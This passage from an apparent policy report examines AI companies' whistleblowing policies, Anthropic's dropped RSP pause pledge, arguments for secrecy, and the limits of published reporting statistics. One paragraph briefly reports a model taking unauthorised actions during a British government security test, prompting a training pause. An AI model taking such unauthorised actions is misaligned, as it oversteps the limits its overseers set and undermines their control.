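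A similar case about a whistleblowing policy would be difficult because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker treats whistleblowers, but it would have some chance in California. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so a consumer could sue if they were false. Nike settled the following year, before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

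Investors have had little success with this kind of claim. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of conduct after a spying scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found he had violated it. Shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it regarded a code of ethics as inherently aspirational. Courts would probably treat a sentence such as "we do not tolerate retaliation" the same way. A false statement that a company had answered every report within 30 days would be riskier, because a court could check it. Debevoise advises companies to be able to substantiate what they claim about AI, and notes that regulators still prioritize AI-related conduct although enforcement has declined overall.

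The SEC has the rule closest to a ban on silent edits. A listed company must disclose within four business days any substantive change to the code of ethics for its chief executive and senior financial officers, or any exemption it gives one of them. The SEC's definition of such a code includes prompt internal reporting of violations. If Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic changed whom employees should tell when the chief executive breaches the code, it might therefore have to disclose the change. The rule does not cover a separate whistleblowing policy.

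SB 53 has a similar rule for safety frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. California could extend the rule to whistleblowing policies with a short amendment, though it would first have to require companies to publish them.

### The pause pledge in Anthropic's RSP

Anthropic's safety framework is a tougher test of public commitment, because keeping its most prominent promise could have become extremely expensive. In September 2023, the company promised to pause developing or deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the framework removed that promise.

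Outsiders easily noticed the change. Anthropic itself announced the rewrite, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge, and GovAI published a detailed comparison of the old and new versions.

They had more trouble with a smaller change 16 months earlier. According to GovAI, the original RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, version 2.0 widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the RSP's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The change log does not mention the wider exception, and it describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

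Many people kept believing that the pledge was firm, partly because Anthropic's staff had told them so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who followed the issue closely, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. The exception was public, but few people had studied it, and confident accounts from insiders carried more weight.

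Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research.
- Tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so Anthropic could not make a convincing public case for a pause.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
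- Some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states.

GovAI adds that the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's change, still calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Another critic, thezvi, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of breaking the pledge later in silence. Both want the company to face consequences, because people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support it, and because future promises from any AI company are now harder to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that firm commitments are a poor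 tool when nobody knows enough to choose the right ones. That is a good reason to promise less in the first place, but a weaker defence for a company whose staff had spent two years telling people that the promise was firm.

The damage to Anthropic seems to have been bearable. It suffered unfriendly headlines and lost the trust of some of its closest observers, but it went public nine months later. It evidently thought that keeping the pledge would be worse than breaking it, as in the last row of the invented example. OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk". Some safety experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, objected to it.

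Publicity influenced what Anthropic did next. The company replaced the pledge with regular Risk Reports and a list of public safety goals, and these led GovAI's researchers, who had first reacted badly, to see the overall change more favourably. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not cover. None of this restores the old pledge, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide against it.

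Anthropic then paused some training without being obliged to. In late summer 2026 it revealed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI had halted some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports both pauses. So a company can behave cautiously without a binding promise, at least for a few weeks after an alarming incident. Adler welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which one-off decisions cannot provide. Whistleblowers also need predictability, because they have to know before reporting how the company will treat them, and its good behaviour in an earlier case is only a rough guide.

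A company gives up far less by keeping a promise to a whistleblower than by pausing a frontier model, so the end of the pause pledge doesn't show that publication is useless for whistleblowing policies. The disappearance of OpenAI's ban on trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers is more relevant. It is also more discouraging in one respect, because the ban was very easy to keep and still disappeared from a public document without any obvious objection.

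### What staff can still report as a breach

Changes to the RSP also affect whistleblowers, because Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of the RSP. When the company promises less in the RSP, its staff can report less under the policy. The table compares some situations under versions 2.2 and 3.0, based on GovAI's comparison and the text of version 3.0.

| Situation | Under the old RSP | Under version 3.0 |
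|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps developing a model without the safeguards it considers necessary | A breach, unless Anthropic has invoked its exception | A breach only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security is too weak to stop a state from stealing a highly advanced model | Probably a breach, although Anthropic never fully defined the standard | Falls short of a recommendation to the industry |
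| A model can replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic has not explained how it has reduced the risks | A breach | No longer a breach |
| Anthropic removes its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | A breach | A breach |
| Anthropic misses one of its public safety goals | No such goals | Not in itself a breach, but Anthropic has to report it |
| Anthropic publishes no Risk Report for a year | No such duty | A breach |

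Anthropic's staff therefore gained some breaches to report and lost others. The new ones are mostly procedural, such as failing to publish a document on time or to get the board's approval. The lost ones include the worries that would matter most to a potential whistleblower, above all that Anthropic is building a model it cannot control safely. An employee can still raise that worry, but may no longer be able to call it a breach of the RSP.

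An earlier revision had the same effect on a smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and lower-quality tests. The change may have been sensible, but it meant that an employee could no longer report a four-month gap between tests as a breach.

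Vaguer promises also give more power to the person who interprets them. Under Version 3.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means and also receives reports of breaches. Deciding whether Anthropic has made a "strong argument" that a model is safe takes much more interpretation than deciding whether it has missed a deadline, and the officer also approves the Risk Reports that contain such arguments.

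Staff need information to spot a breach, and Anthropic has also reduced the number who are guaranteed its complete Risk Reports. In version 3.0, it promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance, noting that they could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions. The company also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, which helps outsiders.

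Comparing Anthropic's two whistleblowing policies would not reveal any of these losses. The company widened the reporting channels in the same month that it reduced what staff could report through them, and in its log it says the revised policy "aligns with RSP Version 3.0". An employee worried about a legal breach has to consult yet another document, because Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

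OpenAI's policy depends on other documents in the same way. It defines misconduct partly by reference to employee handbooks and internal policies, and lists breaches of the Preparedness Framework among its examples of AI safety concerns. The public can follow changes to the framework, but OpenAI could narrow its definition of misconduct by editing a handbook that outsiders have never seen. To make such a change visible, it would have to publish dated versions of the relevant handbook rules along with the whistleblowing policy.

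## Reasons for keeping the policy private, and the replies

AI companies have said very little about why they keep their whistleblowing policies private. The public record consists mainly of a forum comment by an Anthropic employee and a five-word survey answer from xAI. Anyone weighing the case for secrecy therefore has to come up with most of the arguments, some of which are good.

### What companies have said

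In May 2024, Anthropic published a post about its first months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The post mentioned a new policy that let staff report breaches anonymously, but did not include the text of that policy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong couldn't see how sharing the details could do harm, unless the details were weak and made Anthropic look bad.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied in a comment with three reasons for not publishing the policy. Reviewing an internal document before release takes a lot of time. Someone might misread it and jump to conclusions. And the document would matter much less than whether Anthropic followed it, which Hatfield-Dodds assured readers it did. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made this argument officially, and it published a version of the policy 19 months later.

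The reader largely conceded the point and withdrew the suggestion that a secret policy is strong evidence of a bad one, because companies get too little credit for publishing good policies and can lose a lot if they are misunderstood. Another commenter thought the likely damage was trivial, perhaps a few unkind remarks about a decent policy.

xAI gave its reason in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute asked companies with private policies to explain themselves. It answered: "Only applies to xAI employees." This suggests that xAI saw no need to publish, but it doesn't identify any harm from doing so. It also overlooks people outside the company who have an interest in the policy, such as someone considering a job offer or a former employee who wants to know whether they are still protected.

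When the Future of Life Institute asked again in late 2025, xAI left the explanation blank. Some of its other answers had changed too. In July xAI had said that investigations needed management's approval and that staff could not report anonymously. It now said that investigators could act on their own and that staff could report anonymously. It also listed only violations of law as covered, whereas in July it had listed four kinds of concern, including safety problems that break no rule. xAI may have rewritten its policy between the surveys, or it may have filled in one of them wrongly. Unlike xAI's staff, a job candidate can't check which happened.

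The Future of Life Institute recorded no explanation from Meta or from Google, which had presented its code of conduct as a public policy. The lack of an explanation is weak evidence about their motives, since companies rarely explain why they haven't published a document.

Karl Koch said in Transformer that AIWI had offered, both before and after the campaign began, to help the company that sent it a cease-and-desist letter. He said AIWI was comfortable with its legal position but regretted the time and energy the dispute took. The Information also reported the letter, and AIWI mentions it on its website.

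The letter is not public, so it is unclear what the company objected to. Transformer reports that AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. A company could object to a campaign group contacting its staff without having a strong view on publishing its policy. Still, answering a request for a document with a legal threat is expensive, and it could discourage a smaller group from asking.

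### Staff time and hostile readers

Publishing a policy takes staff time. Lawyers have to check it against employment contracts and the laws of several countries, and the press office has to prepare for questions. They have to repeat some of this work after every revision. The people best placed to help may also run the reporting system, so the work could take them away from handling reports.

The cost is still small for a large developer. If ten people each spent 20 hours on the review at $500 an hour, it would cost $100,000, and those assumptions are generous for Anthropic's 2024 policy, which was two pages long. A company has to write and check the rules for its own staff anyway, so publication adds only the work of preparing them for outside readers. Lack of time can justify delaying publication by a few weeks or months, but hardly by several years.

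Misreading is a more serious worry because companies that publish their policies take most of the criticism. AIWI could list seven problems in OpenAI's 2024 policy, while Google's critics had only a code of conduct to quote. Graders also make mistakes, such as giving OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way contact.

However, OpenAI can correct that mistake by pointing to the clause. The Future of Life Institute warns that private policies "can hide restrictive terms". A company with a private policy can deny that its own does so, but outsiders can't check the denial against the text.

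Anthropic's experience suggests that the danger is modest. AIWI called the publication a meaningful step and held back its detailed commentary until it could ask about three unclear points. But AIWI had campaigned for publication, so it had a reason to be kind to a company that published, and a hostile journalist might have been less patient.

An earlier exchange on the forum, in 2024, was also friendly. Hatfield-Dodds described the reporting procedure, including a route to the board through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A reader pointed out that this would be awkward for a complaint about her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Hatfield-Dodds agreed to suggest adding another board member. Posting a few paragraphs had drawn a sensible criticism with almost no downside. However, the policy Anthropic published in December 2025 still named the president as the alternative recipient.

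The critic who had first asked for the details proposed, as a compromise, that an outside auditor read the private policy and publish a verdict. Hostile readers would then have no policy text to quote. But readers would have to trust an auditor whom the company had probably chosen, and an employee could not look up a deadline in the verdict.

### Hotline abuse, trade secrets and redaction

A company might fear that publishing its reporting channels will bring in complaints from angry customers, pranks and fabricated accusations against staff. Investigators would lose time on these and could miss a real warning among them. If the policy gives the name and email address of the person who handles reports, a fraudster could also pose as that person and ask an employee for confidential information.

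Redaction solves most of this problem. Anthropic blanked out contact details in the policy it published, and readers can still see what staff may report, who decides and how the company says it will protect them. But some people who may use the channel can't look up the redacted contact details on an internal website. Anthropic's policy seems to cover research partners, for example, and a former employee may also want to report something. In 2024 Anthropic's anonymous reporting page was open to anyone with the link, partly so that people could use it from a home computer or after leaving the company.

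Meta has a public web page for its hotline but keeps the policy behind it private, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI publishes both. A company worried mainly about nuisance reports would publish the policy and keep the hotline private, so fear of abuse doesn't explain Meta's choice.

The trade-secret argument is usually about what staff may disclose rather than whether to publish the policy. Executives fear that employees will reveal secrets and call it whistleblowing, as Transformer notes, and AI companies have used this fear to argue against whistleblower laws. The fear is a reason to be careful about what staff may disclose, and to whom, but the rules themselves can still be public, and a clear public rule can tell staff exactly where the limits are. American trade-secret law already provides for reporting policies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who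 confidentially disclose a secret to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Employers who want the full range of damages against an employee must tell staff about this protection, and they can do so by referring to their reporting policy.

A policy written in detail for AI work could still contain real secrets. It might name an unreleased model, or list the signs of attempted model theft that staff should report to the security team. A company can redact such details or move them to an internal annex. OpenAI's 13-page policy covers a wide range of AI safety concerns without including any such details.

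Companies could also use redaction as an excuse to remove anything embarrassing. They can reasonably hide names, addresses and security procedures, but if they hide who decides whether to investigate, or when staff may go to a regulator, outsiders can no longer judge the policy. A short label on each redaction, such as "contact details" or "security procedure", would make abuse harder.

### Legal exposure

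Most lawsuits over a broken promise in a whistleblowing policy would be hard for the plaintiff to win, for the reasons given in the discussion of backtracking. But a company's lawyers want to avoid even lawsuits the company would win, because these cost money and expose internal emails. A public policy makes it easier for a dismissed employee's lawyer to compare the company's promises with its conduct before deciding whether to sue.

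Keeping the policy private gives a company only limited protection against an employee who sues over retaliation. The employee may well have read the policy while working there, and their lawyer can normally demand a copy. Secrecy does more to keep the policy from people who have no lawsuit, such as journalists, investors and regulators who haven't yet thought to ask for it.

The legal risk of publishing is greatest for a company with an unlawful policy. If a policy required staff to get the legal department's approval before contacting the SEC, as the Guggenheim Securities manual did, publishing it would reveal evidence against the company. A lawyer would rightly advise against that, but would also advise removing the clause, which would benefit staff.

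### Vaguer promises

The most serious objection is that publication could give staff a worse policy. Suppose a compliance officer, writing only for employees, promises that the company will move anyone who complains of retaliation away from the accused manager within 14 days. The company then decides to publish the policy. Its litigators worry about a case in which the move takes 20 days, so they change the sentence to say that the company may consider interim measures where appropriate. Employees deciding whether to report no longer have a firm promise, and outsiders don't know that the earlier version contained one.

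Publication could also make the policy less candid. An internal guide can warn staff that the legal department represents the company and not them, or that colleagues on a small team may guess who sent an anonymous report. A press office might cut both warnings because they sound bad, although a nervous employee especially needs them.

A company could avoid the loss by keeping a firm internal procedure and publishing a softer summary. Staff would then keep their protections, but outsiders would be reviewing the wrong document. OpenAI labelled its 2024 public text a "Blog Copy" in its answer to the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that the company also had an internal copy. The two may have been identical or differed only in their links. The institute tries to address this problem by rating published policies higher on its transparency scale if they don't depend on internal documents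 that outsiders can't read.

If publication badly weakened policies, one might expect published policies to look worse than private ones. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's 2026 average scores out of ten for the four companies it knows most about.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public for RSP breaches | Public | Private | Private |
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
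| Protecting the reporter | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The published policies don't look weaker overall. But this is a poor test, because it covers only four companies and the scores for Google and Meta depend heavily on their own survey answers. The deadlines Google claims are firmer than the ones OpenAI has published, which is consistent with the objection, but also with companies claiming more in surveys than they put in their policies.

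The history of the two published policies is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's published text doesn't clearly contain the retaliation procedure the company had earlier described to the institute. OpenAI's second public policy was more specific than its first in most respects, but it dropped one of the first's firmest sentences, a ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters.

A better test would compare the last private version of a company's policy with the first public one. Anthropic must have both versions, since it introduced its policy in 2024 and published it in December 2025. A researcher could remove the dates, then count the deadlines, the named recipients and the sentences that use "will" instead of "may". To allow for the effect of new laws, the researcher would also need successive private versions from a company that didn't publish its policy in the same period, such as Google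 or Meta. Nobody seems to have done this for AI companies' whistleblowing policies, so the size of publication's effect is unknown.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy would probably lead lawyers to soften it only a little. They already have reason to soften private policies, because employees can cite those in court too. The law also limits how vague a company can be, at least where SB 53 or the EU directive applies. The risk is greater for promises that go beyond the law, which in AI include many of the rules on dangerous but legal conduct.

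Staff could ask the company to show them the old and new versions side by side before it publishes the policy, so that they at least know which promises the lawyers have removed.

### False confidence

A well-written public policy could also harm the people who trust it. An engineer who reads that the company forbids retaliation might report a concern internally. The company would then know about the problem and could probably guess who raised it, and the engineer may have less legal protection than someone who went straight to the authorities. Koch told Transformer that one benefit of publication is that it tells insiders about their internal options before they consider regulators or the media. But if the internal channel is unsafe, encouraging insiders to use it first puts them at risk.

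AIWI itself reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, and says this is why the National Whistleblower Center urges great caution about internal channels. The 95% may be a version of the "over 90%" figure that AIWI elsewhere attributes to Kohn and others, since Stephen Kohn leads that centre.

AIWI puts the 95% next to its other well-known figure, that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first. It doesn't combine the two, but a reader easily could. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 whistleblowers, 750 go to their company first and 250 go straight to the SEC. If 100 suffer retaliation, 95 are from the first group and five are from the second.

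- Risk after reporting internally first: 95 ÷ 750 = 12.7%
- Risk after going straight to the SEC: 5 ÷ 250 = 2%

Internal reporting would then be about 6.3 times as risky. The total of 100 cases is arbitrary and doesn't affect the ratio. If s is the share of all whistleblowers who report internally first, the general formula is

relative risk = 19 × (1 − s) ÷ s

where 19 is 95% divided by 5%. The result depends heavily on s.

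| Share who report internally first | Implied risk compared with going straight outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times |
| 85% | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times |

The calculation is invalid because the two percentages describe different groups. The 75% describes insiders who received an SEC award, while the 95% describes people who suffered retaliation, most of whom probably received no award. The correct s is the share among everyone who reports wrongdoing, including the many who tell their company and never contact the SEC. Counting those people would push s above 75%. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them had tried an official internal channel before approaching the media or legislators. That is one journalist's impression, but if s is close to 95%, there is little or no extra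 risk. The result is also sensitive to the 95% figure, since replacing it with 90% cuts the ratio at the top of the table from 6.3 to 3.

Another problem is that a person who "first reported internally" may have gone to the SEC later, and the employer may have retaliated because of the second report. This is especially likely in cases under the Dodd-Frank Act, because the act protects only people who have already gone to the SEC. Part of any real difference in risk may also come from anonymity, which a good internal hotline can offer too. A whistleblower can send the SEC an anonymous tip through a lawyer, and an employer can't easily punish someone it hasn't identified.

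None of this makes internal channels safe. The figures are compatible with a large extra risk, a small one or none, so employees would be unwise to rely on them in either direction. Reporting externally can also be dangerous. In 2026 Senator Grassley wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his office and the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the letter his office received on 1 July, both had consistently received exemplary performance reviews. Grassley invited Meta to say if it disagreed.

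Keeping the policy private wouldn't remove the danger of false confidence. Companies already encourage staff to use internal channels, and employees who trust their managers will use them without reading the policy. Publication at least lets an independent lawyer read the rules and warn people before they report. The company can help by stating near the top of the policy that some laws protect only people who report to the authorities, and that staff are free to consult their own lawyer first.

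## What a published policy cannot show about practice

A company can publish an excellent whistleblowing policy while its hotline is broken. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines by sending four inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. About a fifth of the firms had some obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced messages, according to ProMarket. Outsiders can run this kind of test on any hotline with public contact details, including OpenAI's. But even when a hotline responds promptly, the person who receives the report may ignore it, and outsiders can't easily test for that.

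### How good rules fail

Staff may not know the rules, and many of the current and former employees and contractors AIWI interviewed did not. Its research also suggests that AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing, or that the reporting system is a trap. AIWI's campaign page doesn't give the number of interviewees, their companies or how AIWI found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group probably worry more about reporting than their colleagues do, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

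AIWI also runs an anonymous survey that it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey does not track IP addresses, which protects respondents but makes it harder to confirm that they work at an AI company and have answered only once. A company could get a far better figure by surveying its whole staff. *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2024* (Sen, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) assessed 70 companies in the Netherlands for the Dutch branch of Transparency International and found that a third surveyed staff yearly on their awareness of the whistleblowing system.

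Reports can also stall while the company meets its deadlines, because a policy can set the dates of updates much more easily than it can make them useful. An update every 30 days protects the whistleblower if it describes what the investigator has done, but a company could send "still under review" for a year without missing a deadline.

Retaliation is hard to see from the outside because employers can give an innocent explanation for much of it. Cornelis van der Werf, who chairs the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, says that around 90% of people who report a problem with their employer suffer for it, although the law protects them. That figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, since people whose reports went smoothly have little reason to contact the authority. Examples in the DutchNews article *Reports to whistleblowers' advice line up by 50% in a year* include being ordered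 not to speak to colleagues, being moved to another team and being fired. An employer can describe the order as protecting the investigation and the transfer as protecting the reporter.

Even a legal victory may come too late to help a whistleblower. Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, according to AIWI's collection of stories from six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies. He won both of the legal cases he brought and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed.

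The same collection includes 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists, one of which shows how easily anonymity can be lost. In February 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask OpenAI to confirm the account. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the tool on hotline reports, but a similar one could probably narrow down who wrote an anonymous report. OpenAI's current policy no longer explicitly bans trying to find out.

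### Meta's and Alibaba's treatment of critics

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute called Meta's scores for policy quality "reasonable but undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and by other suppression of dissent. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed the agreement when she left. Meta later obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, and her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

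Meta argues that Wynn-Williams signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also notes that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that protects workers' rights, found some of Meta's earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal because they were too broad.

Meta could treat Wynn-Williams this way for publishing a memoir and still handle every internal hotline complaint fairly. But employees judge the risk of speaking up by what happened to other critics, so an engineer at Meta who has read about $50,000 penalties may not be reassured by a ban on retaliation.

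The institute's detailed scores gave Meta ten out of ten for confidentiality and for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but zero for stating that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. That zero was a warning, but it was hidden in Meta's overall average of 4.7. If Meta published the policy, employees could check for such an exception themselves, but they would still have to learn from the news how aggressively Meta enforces its agreements.

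Alibaba is a better example than Meta of a gap between a published policy and practice, because Meta keeps its policy private. Alibaba's public code of ethics protects people who report violations, but readers could not have predicted from it how the company would handle a case in 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault that year after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager. It later fired the employee, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation, and dismissed ten others who had publicised the case internally.

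### What outcome figures could add

Companies could give outsiders some evidence about practice by publishing figures on how their whistleblowing systems perform, which AIWI calls Level 2 transparency. Both AIWI and Sen and colleagues recommend counting reports, anonymous reports and retaliation complaints, among other things. Each of these figures can be interpreted in a reassuring way, but that interpretation may be wrong.

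| Figure | Reassuring interpretation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Few reports mean few problems | Staff may not know about the channel or trust it |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | A low share means staff feel safe giving their names | Staff who doubt that the hotline is anonymous may stay silent |
| Share upheld | A high share means the company takes reports seriously | Staff may report only what they can prove, or the company may discard weak reports before counting |
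| Time to close a case | Fast closure means an efficient process | The company may close cases without investigating, or leave the hardest ones open and out of the average |
| Retaliation complaints | No complaints mean no retaliation | Someone who has suffered for one report may not risk another |
| Reporters still employed a year later | A high share means reporting is safe | The company can't track anonymous reporters, and unhappy staff may stay for their shares |

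The share of reports upheld is especially hard to apply to AI safety concerns. An investigator can decide whether someone falsified an expense claim, but may be unable to reach a clear verdict on whether a model is too risky to release. OpenAI's review of such concerns is not a formal investigation, so its statistics could leave them out. A company would need to count these concerns separately and publish what it did about them, such as how often it ran more tests or delayed a launch.

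Retaliation figures depend on who judges the complaints. Organisations in North America that use the reporting company NAVEX upheld 17% of retaliation complaints in 2024, a four-year high, while those in the Asia-Pacific region upheld 28%, according to Mondaq. These rates may be low because most complaints are unfounded, or because employers are reluctant to find against their own managers. An allegation alone doesn't prove retaliation. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, told an employment tribunal that the company had retaliated after she reported a manager, whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct. The judge rejected all three of her claims, the Future of Life Institute reports.

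### An example with two companies

Suppose two AI companies each have 2,000 employees. All the figures in the table are invented, and each report concerns a different problem.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | | |
| Reports received | 10 | 60 |
| Anonymous reports | 2 (20%) | 30 (50%) |
| Reports upheld | 8 (80%) | 24 (40%) |
| Median time to close | 15 days | 45 days |
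| Retaliation complaints | 0 | 3 |
| Named reporters still employed after a year | 7 of 8 (88%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| **Not published** | | |
| Serious problems that staff noticed | 100 | 80 |
| Share of those problems reported | 10% | 75% |
| Problems never reported | 90 | 20 |

Company B confirmed three times as many problems as Company A, and its staff left far fewer unreported, yet Company A looks better on every published figure. Company A's staff reported only one problem in ten, probably the ones they could easily prove, which would explain why the company upheld a high share of reports and decided them quickly.

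The employment figures provide almost no evidence about retaliation. If 15% of all staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, about one of Company A's eight named reporters and four or five of Company B's 30 would have left anyway, which is very close to the number who did. A company that publishes such figures should therefore also publish its normal staff turnover.

The same published figures would also fit a Company A whose staff noticed only ten serious problems all year and reported every one, and that company would be an excellent place to work. To know which case is real, an outsider needs an estimate of how many problems go unreported. An anonymous survey could provide one by asking all staff whether they noticed something serious in the past year and whether they reported it. Without a survey, a company that persuades more of its staff to speak up may look as if its conduct is getting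 worse.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on whether a high number of reports is a good or bad sign comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The reports date from 2004 to 2017 (Welch, 2021, *Value of Compliance Data*). AIWI calls this a George Washington University study, after Welch's university at the time.

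After controlling for other differences between firms, Stubben and Welch found that firms with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. This is consistent with reports helping managers fix problems early. If more reports mainly meant more wrongdoing, those firms should have had more legal trouble.

This is a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a scandal. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines, because a well-run firm may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer rules. The result also may not carry over to AI safety. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment, while only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which American law required the hotlines. If AI safety reports are as rare, a company's total will mostly reflect human resources problems. And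 building a dangerous model may be legal, so it might never lead to a fine.

The study did not test the effects of publication. NAVEX gave the researchers restricted access to confidential records, so any benefits came from systems whose results the public couldn't see. AIWI cites the study for the claim that public feedback makes whistleblowing policies more effective, but the study doesn't support that claim. If anything, it suggests that internal reporting can work well without public scrutiny.

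In the Dutch study, Sen and colleagues found that 54% of the 70 companies, up from 35% in 2019, published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. So publishing such figures is practical, at least for established companies, and AI developers that refuse can't argue that no company does it.

Only 29 companies answered the questionnaire, and the researchers scored the other 41 from public information. This makes little difference to the 54% figure for companies publishing statistics externally, since those statistics are public. It matters much more for the finding that only 39% of companies shared case outcomes with their own staff. The researchers call it remarkable that this was lower than the share publishing externally, but they also admit that outsiders often can't see what a company circulates internally, so the true figure is probably higher.

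The method also partly explains Google's place near the bottom of the Dutch ranking, which AIWI uses as evidence of weak internal systems. Google did not answer the questionnaire, and it scored zero for culture based on public information alone. Companies that answered averaged 73% overall, compared with 53% for those that didn't. Google's system may still be poor, but the ranking doesn't separate that from the effect of not answering.

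The study can't show whether publishing statistics made any system better. The average score rose from 45% to 61% between 2019 and 2024, but the researchers credit much of the improvement to a stronger whistleblower law that the Netherlands introduced in 2023. They also warn that a high score doesn't mean protection works in practice. To isolate the effect of publication, a study would have to measure staff trust at similar companies under the same law, before and after some of them began publishing.

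### Why small companies risk exposing reporters

Detailed figures can identify people when a company receives few reports. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) covers 2.15 million reports in 2024 from over 4,000 organisations with nearly 70 million employees, or about three reports per 100 employees. That average is probably too high for small companies, because NAVEX left out customers with fewer than ten reports. Even at that rate, a start-up with 30 employees would receive about one report a year.

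If a start-up announced that it had received one report in a year, about AI safety, and had rejected it, colleagues could probably guess who had made it. The figure would also be nearly worthless as evidence, because if reports arrive independently at an average of one a year, the start-up would receive none in about 40% of years by chance.

Large companies have the same problem when they divide their figures into categories. Suppose a developer discloses that it received 14 reports, 12 of them about workplace conduct, but withholds the number about AI safety because it is below five. If those are the only two categories, a reader can subtract to find that two reports were about AI safety. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold the workplace figure too, or combine several years. Rolling totals can leak information in the same way, because a reader can compare one period with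 the next.

A small company could instead publish facts about the system that don't describe individual cases, such as staff survey results or the date an outsider last tested the hotline. Several small companies could also give their figures to an independent body that publishes only the combined total. Combining the figures would protect reporters better, but a job candidate could not tell which company had a problem.

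### What AI companies have disclosed

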